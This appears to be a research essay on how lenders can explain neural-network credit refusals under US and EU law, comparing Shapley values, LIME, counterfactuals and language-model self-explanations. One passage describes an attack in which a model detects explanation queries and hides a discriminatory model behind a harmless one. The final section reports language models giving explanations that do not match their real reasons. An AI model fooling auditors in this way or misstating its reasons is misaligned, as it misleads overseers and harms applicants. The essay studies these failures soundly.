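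A slope of 0.375 for income means that, for applicants close to this one, higher income goes with a higher score. It doesn't show that her income was low, since an applicant with a very high income could also have a positive slope. Before the lender can cite income in the notice as a reason for the refusal, it must choose what to compare her income with. Shapley values include this comparison in the calculation.

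### Shapley values and the baseline

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP method on it, with the inputs as the players and the model's output as the gain. In the version that is easiest to follow, the analyst picks a baseline profile and switches its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score moves at each switch. The size of each movement can depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

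φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Two inputs have only two orders. Take the baseline with an income of 5 and a debt of 2, which scores 3.

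- If income switches first, the score goes from 3 to max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, a change of −2. Debt then takes it from 1 to 0, a change of −1.
- If debt switches first, the score goes from 3 to max(0, 5 − 4) = 1, a change of −2. Income then takes it from 1 to 0, a change of −1.

The average for income is (−2 − 1) / 2 = −1.5, and the average for debt is also −1.5. They add up to −3, which is the full difference between the applicant's score and the baseline score.

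Now compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 5 and a debt of 4, and who just passes with a score of 1. The debts are equal, so switching debt changes nothing in either order. Switching income takes the score from 1 to 0. The Shapley values are −1 for income and 0 for debt, and the lender would name income alone. Other baselines give other reasons:

| Baseline (income, debt) | Baseline's score | Value for income | Value for debt | Reason for the notice |
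|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | Income and debt |
| 5, 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Income |
| 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Debt |
| 0, 0 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | Debt |

In the last row, every baseline input is zero. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes this as a common choice that can give counterintuitive results, because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. Here the baseline is a profile the lender would refuse, and the applicant's income counts in her favour because it is above zero.

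Analysts often use a set of baselines, called a background dataset. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that a widely used form of SHAP then amounts to computing the values for each baseline separately and averaging them. With the first two rows of the table as the background, income gets −1.25 and debt −0.75. Averaging the two profiles first saves time, but the resulting single baseline, with an income of 5 and a debt of 3, gives values of −1.5 and −0.5. This shortcut gives the same values as the full method for linear models, but not reliably for a network with a bend in it.

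Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy a short list of desirable properties, including that they add up to the difference being explained. Their proof assumes that a way of handling absent inputs has already been chosen. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) objected that analysts handle absent inputs in several ways, which can produce very different results. They proposed the single-baseline version used in the table and called it Baseline Shapley.

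An alternative fills in the absent inputs with values from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs already switched. If people with an income of 3 tend to have small debts, the calculation uses small debts. This avoids unrealistic combinations, but it splits credit between correlated inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives an example in which an input the model never uses gets as much credit as one it does use. This is a risk for US lenders, because Regulation B allows them to cite only factors their systems scored.

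The formula also becomes expensive as inputs are added. Each extra input doubles the number of profiles to score, from four in the loan example to 1,024 with ten inputs and about a million with twenty. For larger models, Lundberg and Lee devised Kernel SHAP, which scores a sample of the mixed profiles and fits a linear surrogate to them, much as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. Where LIME's analyst picks a distance and a width, Kernel SHAP gives a profile with |S| switched inputs the weight

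(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of ways to choose |S| inputs out of n. With these weights and no complexity penalty, the coefficients are the Shapley values. This removes the choice of neighbourhood from LIME, but the choice of baseline remains.

### From attributions to a notice

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, shows how to derive the reasons for refusing credit from a neural network. The researchers simulated 50,000 credit card customers and trained a network on ten inputs to predict default. They constrained the network so that, for example, an extra overdue account could never lower the predicted risk. Their hypothetical lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%.

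The researchers used a baseline profile with every input at its 75th percentile, after reversing the scale for credit age. The network predicted a 1.6% probability of default for this profile and 29.4% for one refused applicant, a gap of 3.24 in log odds. The age of the applicant's oldest credit product contributed 1.93 of that gap, credit inquiries over the past 12 months contributed 1.01, and card inquiries over the past 24 months contributed 0.19. Positive numbers are unfavourable because the network predicts default. Because the two inquiry counts overlap, the researchers merged the ten inputs into five groups and computed the values again. Credit age then accounted for 59% of the gap and inquiries for 36%, and these became the two reasons for the refusal.

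The lender still has to put these reasons into words. The sample forms in Regulation B, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, include "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report", which fits the second reason well. The nearest entry for the first is "Limited credit experience", which is less exact. A lender can't just tick the closest entry, so it would be safer to write "Age of oldest credit account" under "Other".

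The loan example has the same problem. If the analyst's baseline makes income the only reason, the obvious entry is "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but the network has no input for the amount requested. The entry "Excessive obligations in relation to income" describes the formula almost perfectly, but no row of the table leads to it directly, because Shapley values divide a joint effect into separate shares that don't show the effect was joint.

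This division can also keep an important factor off the notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses the Wells Fargo procedure and gives an example. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each factor in the combination, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the combination would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the factors named. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would have no reason to check it.

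Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case. But some models may apply the same penalty whether one or both of two factors are bad. When both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute none of it to either factor.

### Counterfactual search as an optimisation problem

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing up the score. It describes a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision, ideally the smallest one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) obtains it by turning the training procedure around. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. It looks for the profile x′ that minimises

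λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is small when the new profile's score is close to the target y′, which is 1 for the loan. The second term is the distance between the new profile and the real one. The number λ sets how much the target matters relative to the distance, and the procedure raises λ until the score is close enough.

The loan example can be solved by hand. Approval needs income − debt to be at least 1, and the applicant's figure is −1, so she must raise it by 2. If only her income changes, it must rise from 3 to 5, which gives max(0, 5 − 4) = 1. If only her debt changes, it must fall from 4 to 2, which gives max(0, 3 − 2) = 1. She could also raise her income by 1 and cut her debt by 1.

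An optimiser that follows slopes gets no guidance towards the target if it starts from the applicant's own data, because the network is flat there. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends running the search several times from random starting points and keeping the best result. The analyst also has to choose λ carefully. If each unit of income adds 1 to the distance and only income may change, the search with λ at 5 settles on an income of 4.9 and a score of 0.9, which is still a refusal. With λ at 50, the score reaches 0.99. The lender must round the income up, or the applicant will be given a target that doesn't get her the loan.

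The analyst's main decision is how to measure distance, because this determines which profile counts as closest. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* proposes

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely input k varies. To compute it, take the median of the input, measure how far each person is from that median, and take the median of those distances. Changing an input that varies widely therefore costs little. The formula also tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which makes for a short explanation.

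For the loan, three reasonable measures give three answers:

| Distance measure | Income up by 2 | Debt down by 2 | Both by 1 | Closest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD of 2 for income, 1 for debt | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Raise income |
| MAD of 1 for income, 2 for debt | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Cut debt |
| Sum of squared changes | 4 | 4 | 2 | Change both |

The same thing happens in a larger network. In the 2017 paper, researchers trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted a below-average result for one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With plain squared distances, the search for changes that would produce an average prediction raised the grade average to 5.3 and barely changed the exam score. After the researchers adjusted for how much each input varies,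 the search raised the grade average only to 3.4 and the exam score to 33.4. Both solutions also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

The lender must also decide which inputs the search may change. It can freeze inputs such as age, or offer the applicant several counterfactuals so that she can choose a realistic one. If the search stops early, it may return a profile that would be approved but isn't the closest. An income of 9 would also get this applicant her loan, but a letter naming that figure would make her think she was much further from approval than she was.

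This method gives the lender a sentence with less rewriting than the other three do: "We would have approved your application if your income had been €50,000 and your debt unchanged." The sentence is useful, and anyone with access to the network can check it. But it doesn't establish that income was the reason for the refusal, because it is equally true that the lender would have approved the application if the debt had been €20,000 and the income unchanged.

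### Choices that the laws leave open

Every result so far comes from the same network and applicant. Depending on the method and its settings, the lender could name income, debt, both or nothing without making an arithmetic error.

The official commentary on Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes as *Comment for 1002.9*, leaves the method of selecting reasons to the lender. For a scoring system, the lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable. The two comparisons may produce different reasons, and the commentary does not rank them.

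Shanklin and colleagues argue for a baseline close to the approval boundary. A notice is meant to explain why an application failed instead of passing, and an applicant learns more from the standard she missed than from the profile of an ideal customer. The Wells Fargo baseline had a 1.6% risk of default, far below the limit of 25%, although Nair and colleagues allow for other choices, including the nearest point on the boundary.

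I find this argument convincing, but it still allows more than one explanation in the loan example. A profile with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 lies exactly on the approval line, and so does one with an income of 3 and a debt of 2. Comparing the woman with the first profile makes income the only reason, while comparing her with the second makes it debt. If the lender averages over real applicants near the line, the explanation depends on who those applicants are. Two lenders with identical networks could send her different reasons because one has richer and more indebted customers.

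Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They used simulated credit files and a model made of decision trees, but the Shapley calculation is the same as for a network. They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the refused applicant. Switching from one group to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%.

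In the most extreme case, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her available credit. The randomly chosen applicants also used 53% on average, so comparing her with them made the overdue account the leading reason. The similar applicants had all made late payments too but used only 27% of their credit on average, so her credit use became the leading reason when she was compared with them.

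European law leaves at least as much room for choice. The CJEU suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have altered the result, but it did not specify how to measure the size of a change. The "main elements" of a decision under Article 86 of the AI Act could come from any row of the Shapley table. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, warn that LIME and SHAP are sensitive to the chosen neighbourhood or background data, and that counterfactuals are sensitive to the distance measure. The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" rules out reasons taken from another calculation, but it does not obviously determine which baseline to use, because each row of the table reports real outputs of the network that refused her.

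A lender could state the comparison it chose along with the reason: "Your income was lower than that of applicants with similar debts whom we approved." The applicant could then see that a different comparison might have given her debt as the reason. None of these laws expressly requires lenders to state the comparison, and under Regulation B the single word "income" can be enough.

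## Where explanations of neural networks fall short of the legal duty

A lender can always compute some explanation of a neural network's refusal, but the law requires one that is faithful, specific to the case and short enough to read. Under the GDPR, the explanation should also help the applicant contest the decision. Several methods meet the first three requirements fairly well, but they do much worse when an applicant tries to draw conclusions from the letter explaining the refusal.

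### Scoring the methods against Article 86

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well explanation methods fit the AI Act. A legal expert on the team translated each duty into properties of an explanation. On their reading of Article 86, an explanation must name every input that influenced the output (no false negatives) and no others (no false positives). It must be brief, and it must be stable, so that similar applicants get similar explanations. They count resistance to deliberate manipulation as half a requirement.

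The researchers then rated ten methods on each property from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully present). ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. After dividing each rating by 5, they calculate the compliance score for Article 86 as

S = (F + R + B) / 3, with

F = (no false positives + no false negatives) / 2,

R = (stability + 0.5 × resistance to manipulation) / 1.5,

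B = brevity.

SHAP has ratings of 5 for both parts of faithfulness, 4 for both parts of robustness and 3 for brevity. Its score is therefore (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8, the highest.

| Method | Faithfulness (F) | Robustness (R) | Brevity (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM and DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
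| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anchors finds a short rule, such as "debt above €40,000 means refusal", that holds for most similar profiles. RuleSHAP fits a set of rules using Shapley values, while CEM and DiCE look for small changes that would reverse the decision. The researchers name only RuleSHAP in third place, but they gave CEM and DiCE the same score.

The ranking of methods did not change when Sovrano and colleagues raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not vary the ratings, which matter more. If SHAP were rated 3 instead of 5 on both parts of faithfulness, it would score 0.67 and Anchors would lead. Lower ratings would be easy to defend. The 5s are for exact Shapley values, which a lender usually has to approximate when its model has many inputs. The stability rating also assumes a fixed model and input and does not reflect the choice of comparison group,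 although Sudjianto and Burakov found that changing this group changed the leading reason for about a third of refusals.

The score also covers only part of Article 86. A deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure as well as the main elements of the decision, and analysing the network cannot show how often loan officers overrule it. The ratings also do not measure whether an applicant understands the explanation or can act on it. Sovrano and colleagues accept that a high score does not prove compliance and suggest that lawyers and engineers test the scores on real systems.

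### What an applicant can conclude from an explanation

SHAP gets the highest ratings for faithfulness largely because of its mathematical properties, such as that its values add up to the difference being explained. An explanation can have these properties and still reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues give a precise test of whether an explanation reveals this.

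Suppose an applicant knows her score and the general type of function the lender uses, for instance a decision tree. Many functions of that type would have given her the same score, and a useful explanation should allow her to rule some of them out. Let F be the set of all functions of that type, f the lender's function and x₀ the applicant. The test compares two subsets of F:

- F_predict contains every function that gives x₀ the same score as f;
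- F_explain contains every function in F_predict that also fits the explanation.

Now draw a random sample S of n profiles. Write F_predict|S for all the lists of scores that functions in F_predict can produce on the sample, and F_explain|S for the lists that remain possible after the explanation. The explanation is informative for that n if

Pr( F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S ) > 0.

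To pass this test, an explanation must have some chance of ruling out at least one pattern of results for a randomly drawn sample of people. A method is informative for a type of function if its explanations pass for every function of that type, almost every applicant and every sufficiently large sample. It is fully uninformative if its explanations almost never rule out any pattern, however large the sample. The test is very easy to pass, but common methods fail it unless the function is simple.

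| Method | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | All differentiable functions; continuously differentiable functions with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Differentiable functions with limits on both the slope and how fast the slope changes; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees with one input each | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |
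| Anchors | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a fixed maximum depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees with a fixed maximum depth; functions with a limit on how fast the score changes, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score |
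| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

In the proof for gradients, any function that gives the applicant the right score can be bent in a tiny region around her until its slope matches the explanation. If the region is small enough, nobody in the sample falls inside it and their scores don't change, so the explanation rules out none of the scores they could have received. The proof for SHAP is similar. Her Shapley values depend on the function's average and on profiles that share at least one value with hers, and a deep tree can reproduce any scores on the sample without changing either. Collecting explanations from other applicants does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap).

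The nearest counterfactual is more informative because everyone closer to the applicant than that counterfactual gets the same decision as she did. But the search software that lenders use is rarely guaranteed to find it.

These results are slightly less bad for neural networks than they look. The proofs for SHAP and anchors concern trees, and a trained network is a fixed function with a limit on how fast its score can change as its inputs change. If the lender tells the applicant this limit, she can learn more. In the two-input loan network, for example, the score moves by at most 1 for every €10,000 of combined change in income and debt. If a counterfactual scores 1.2 and the pass mark is 1, everyone within a combined €2,000 of that profile would also pass. A counterfactual that only just passes offers no such margin. For a large network, the limit a lender can prove may be too loose to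 be useful.

The definition is also strict. An applicant who receives a counterfactual learns that one other profile would have passed, which can be useful if she can reach that profile. The test doesn't count this because a random sample has no chance of containing exactly that profile. It also counts only what she can exclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future research. They still think explanations can be useful, for example to an engineer looking for bugs, who can tolerate an occasional false lead.

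A refused applicant might raise her income slightly above the figure in her refusal letter, pay off a little debt and apply again, expecting to be approved, but an ordinary counterfactual explanation does not guarantee that she will be.

### Conflicting explanations and who chooses between them

An engineer with two conflicting explanations can investigate further, but an applicant sees only the one the lender sends. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) centres its criticism on this difference. Everyone wants the most revealing explanation in a cooperative setting such as debugging, but in an adversarial setting the provider knows that the recipient may use the explanation against them. When a model has dozens or hundreds of inputs, different methods and settings give many different explanations of the same decision,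 and a bank can pick a harmless one. An outsider could hardly tell, since each explanation comes from a recognised method.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that inspections would solve this. An examiner without full access to the model can check little more than whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner who can run the model freely doesn't need the explanation, because it is better to test the model's decisions directly. They conclude that if a legislature wants to leave no discretion to organisations that use a black box for some purpose, it would have to ban black boxes for that purpose.

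Later research has supported the technical part of this argument. Günther and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2024) among those who found that explanation methods often give widely different results. They also cite Sharma and colleagues (2024) on a subtler form of manipulation, in which a developer selects a model because its explanations look harmless. A regulator would not prevent this by fixing the explanation method in advance.

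A developer can also build a model so that the explanation method gives misleading results. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial profiles, many of which look unlike any real applicant. The developer can add a component that detects such profiles and passes them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model decides on the real applicants. Slack and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on both methods in 2020. Sovrano and colleagues rated SHAP 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, which seems generous given this attack.

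Leonelli (2026) goes further in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, arguing that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that has no formal relationship to the model. This claim is too strong. LIME's surrogate is an approximation, but exact Shapley values are calculated from the model's own outputs, and anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running it.

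The law already forbids some of these tricks. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and Regulation B requires the factors actually considered. A lender that hid a discriminatory model behind a harmless one would meet neither requirement. Choosing the most convenient of several true explanations is harder to challenge. Regulators could narrow the choice by prescribing a method and a comparison group.

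Lenders and applicants also share some interests. A bank earns money from people who repay, so it has little reason to hide that a customer's income was too low. But if its model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, the bank has strong reason to hide that, and applicants most need the truth in cases like this.

### What a counterfactual can expose

Even an honest lender's counterfactual may not help someone who thinks the decision was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine when a counterfactual would give a layperson grounds to demand that an organisation revoke a fully automated decision. They require only that the information show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review but not necessarily to overturn the decision. They then consider three ways a decision can go wrong.

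The first is discrimination, where counterfactuals are most useful. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Knowing that a better result would have got him an interview would have helped his case, although he would still have had to show that the result reflected his illness and that the illness had little bearing on the work. But the employer's software might have given him a different counterfactual, that more work experience would have got him an interview, and this could have been equally true. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually search for the smallest change, or for one the person can make, but a person who suspects discrimination needs to know whether characteristics they can't change, such as race, affected the decision.

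Testing for discrimination may also take many counterfactuals. A model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Testing every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics with one alternative each, and 1,023 for ten such characteristics.

The second problem is that a model may rely on a pattern that holds in general but not for a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, with the explanation that his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, but only if the software mentions his diet and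 he knows enough medicine to recognise the argument.

Errors in the data or the calculation are the hardest to find this way. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. She can spot the error if the refusal letter says what ratio would have been enough, because hers is already lower, but not if the letter mentions only her savings. It would be simpler and more reliable for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

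This last objection is weaker in the EU than elsewhere, because the GDPR already entitles Aisha to her data and the CJEU expects people to use that right to check for errors. A faulty formula is harder to catch. If all the inputs are correct, she can find the mistake only if the bank also shows her the ratio it calculated.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a more general limit. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved someone almost identical. If the two deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but that may be the other person. The counterfactual therefore proves only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant. Anchors have the same limitation.

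LIME proves even less. Suppose that in its surrogate, a higher income lowers the chance of approval, although a higher income never makes repayment less likely. If the surrogate fits closely enough, some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong, but every decision there could still be right. Since most models make errors somewhere, Freiesleben and colleagues consider this evidence far too weak to overturn a decision. It could still be a reason to look at the file again, which is all that Huang and Grote ask for.

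### Proposed repairs

Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own questions to the model. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better test result, and then with a different race. This would have let Behm, rather than the employer, choose the counterfactuals, drawing on things only Behm knew. Huang and Grote also propose providing model cards, short documents about a model's performance that could be extended to list the inputs the model relies on most. Case workers with legal and statistical knowledge would help people decide what to ask.

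Each part of this has drawbacks. Someone with unlimited queries could copy the model or infer other people's data, so organisations would have to limit queries, and a person might reach the limit without finding the fault. Better-off applicants might also learn to game the system. Case workers are expensive, and Huang and Grote do not say how much expense is reasonable.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model, mainly to show that correcting a wrong entry would reverse the decision. They add that people should be able to submit evidence the model did not use. For example, a student flagged for cheating by a program could submit handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

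Their third, less familiar proposal is that lenders disclose the minimum chance that a model is wrong about an applicant. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random starting values, and different choices can produce equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. If she should be refused, 30 models are wrong, and if she should be approved, 70 are. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a model drawn at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

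An applicant could easily misread the 30% as the probability that her refusal was wrong. But it refers to models the lender didn't use, and the model that refused her may have been correct. The figure still shows that her result depended on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a review.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already grants access to all of this, and that an organisation offering only XAI explanations has not made an adequate effort to comply. Their case for additional evidence is strong, because Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view. Their case for queries and alternative models is weaker, because the CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be enough and did not give CK the comparison scores.

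*Beyond Explanation* (2026) places these problems among five ways a challenge can fail, and finds that both research and regulation concentrate on the first, opacity. An applicant who learns that she has an "insufficient credit history" still can't check whether the assessment is accurate or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Even with better evidence, she would need someone to hear her complaint, a clear standard to judge it by and an effective remedy.

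### Whether applicants need a justification instead

Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that technical explanations, however accurate, have the wrong content for borrowers. The argument relies on a distinction from philosophy and legal theory between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge must give reasons based on the facts and the law, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired during deliberation. If the court relied on an expert, the judgment can't just say that the expert decided.

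Górski wants banks that rely on a credit score to meet a similar standard. The bank would give a refused applicant the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument leading from these to the refusal. The legal basis would be Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, because that article requires an explanation that goes beyond the logic of the processing. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) discusses Jongepier and Keymolen's related idea that people who have a right to reasons from a human decision-maker must not lose that right when software replaces the human.

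A justification would be easier to answer than a list of Shapley values, but it can be sound and still misrepresent the decision. Suppose a network refuses an applicant largely because of her postcode. The bank writes that her debts exceed 40% of her income and that this is too high for a loan of this size. The figures are correct, the argument is reasonable and she can respond to it, but the network never applied a 40% limit and approved other customers with higher debts. The letter would hide the real reason, and neither the GDPR nor Regulation B would allow that.

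The comparison with judges also has a weakness. How a judge privately reached a conclusion matters less because the written reasons must support the judgment by themselves, and a higher court can set it aside if they don't. Lenders are mostly free to set their own lending policy, so a borrower usually can't ask a comparable body to review whether the lender's reasons were good enough. Her main protection is the requirement that the lender state its real reasons.

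The bank could solve this by having a loan officer make a new decision on the case based on the stated grounds, with the score as one piece of evidence. The justification would then be true, but the bank would have changed how it makes decisions and would lose much of the speed it gained from automation.

Górski reports no new experiment on whether borrowers do better with justifications, and relies partly on earlier studies in which lawyers struggled to understand XAI output. He also suggests that language models could write the justifications, but acknowledges that they can invent facts and may need a layer of logical rules to constrain them. Fluent text would make it harder to notice when a justification doesn't match the real decision. A borrower therefore first needs a faithful explanation, and then someone to connect it to the facts of her case and the lender's rules.

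*An Uninterpretable Right* reaches the harsher conclusion that rights to explanation reassure people but ultimately mislead them, because legal and machine reasoning don't match. That conclusion is too strong for duties that don't depend on the network's reasoning.

### Which duties a neural network can meet

The table sorts the main duties by what a lender using a neural network would need in order to meet them.

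| Duty | Can a network meet it? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system's part in the decision (AI Act, Article 86; California; Colorado) | Yes, now | An honest account of the organisation's own procedure |
| Show which personal data the system used (GDPR) | Yes, now | A record of the inputs |
| Say how far a change in the data would have altered the result (suggested by the CJEU) | Yes, now | Running the network on the changed data |
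| Give the principal reasons or main elements (Regulation B; AI Act, Article 86) | Reliably only if constrained | Limits on how inputs combine, and a stated comparison |
| Enable staff to interpret the output and know its limits (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Reliably only if constrained | A useful limit on how fast the score can change, plus testing |
| Show the person that the decision was wrong (a strict reading of the right to contest in the GDPR) | Not with any current explanation method | Correct data, further evidence and a human review |

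The fourth row is the most debatable. Regulation B lets lenders choose the method, so a US court might well accept reasons taken from the Shapley values of an unconstrained network. But Shanklin and colleagues showed that a notice based on these values can omit an important combination of inputs. A network that computes a separate contribution for each input and adds them up avoids this problem, although the ranking still depends on the comparison group.

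The answer in the last row depends on what it means to contest a decision. If an applicant only has to give the lender a reason to look again, some explanations are enough, such as a counterfactual showing that she would have passed if she were a man. If she has to prove that the lender should have approved her, no explanation of the network is enough, because it describes what the model computed, not whether she would have repaid the loan. For that she needs the human intervention that Article 22 of the GDPR provides for, from a person with the authority to consider new evidence and change the result.

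## Language models and the explanations they write

A bank could also give the whole application to a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and ask it to approve or refuse the loan. The model would return a decision with several fluent paragraphs of reasons, more than any method described so far can produce. But the same network generates those paragraphs, and they may not accurately describe the calculation behind the decision.

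### Why free text changes the problem

The credit models in the earlier examples take a fixed list of inputs, so an explanation can name income or debt. A language model processes an application as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and any of them can affect the result. If a clumsy covering letter counts against an applicant, the lender has no input called "tone" to cite. The lender could calculate a feature attribution for every token, but the applicant would learn very little from a score for the word "although".

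Many attribution methods delete or mask words to see how the model's output changes, which produces text unlike anything a real applicant would write. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone changes the input, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. A model that was never trained on masked text fails the second condition, regardless of the scores.

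The bank also knows less about such a model. A credit network is trained on repayment records for a single purpose, while a general-purpose language model was not designed around loan defaults and may also summarise medical notes and write software. A bank that rents access over the internet usually can't see the model's weights. Many models generate text partly at random, so the same application can get different answers on different runs.

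The lender could look for the reasons in three places:

- an account that the model writes after giving its decision;
- the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, often called its chain of thought;
- the network's activations, which are the numbers its units output while it processes the application.

A language model writes one token at a time and calculates each from all the text so far. An explanation can therefore influence the model's answer only if the model writes it before the answer.

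### Accounts written after the decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judged these accounts by whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models profiles from seven datasets and asked, for instance, whether an employee was likely to leave a company. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer for a similar profile, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

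gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it, the explanation removes a third of the errors (0.1 / 0.3), for a score of about 33%. The models scored between 11% and 36.5%.

That information is useful, but most of it did not depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer, the gain for the three best models in the Qwen 3 family fell only from 34.2% to 31.2%. The largest fall in any family was 4.3 percentage points.

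Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one test, a car could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so that principle can't have been the whole reason. A lender needs the reasons in each letter to be true, and explanations that are good on average do not guarantee this.

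*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations closer to the counterfactuals that the CJEU suggested. Ten open models classified texts, such as film reviews, and then edited each text as little as possible to try to change their own answer. The researchers ran each edited text through the same model to check whether its answer changed. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

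In one version, the model first had to name the evidence behind its answer and then edit that evidence. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. A reviewer who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less faithful ones. A bank can easily detect this failure by running the edited application through the model, but a vague sentence such as "the overall financial profile raised concerns" would be much harder to check.

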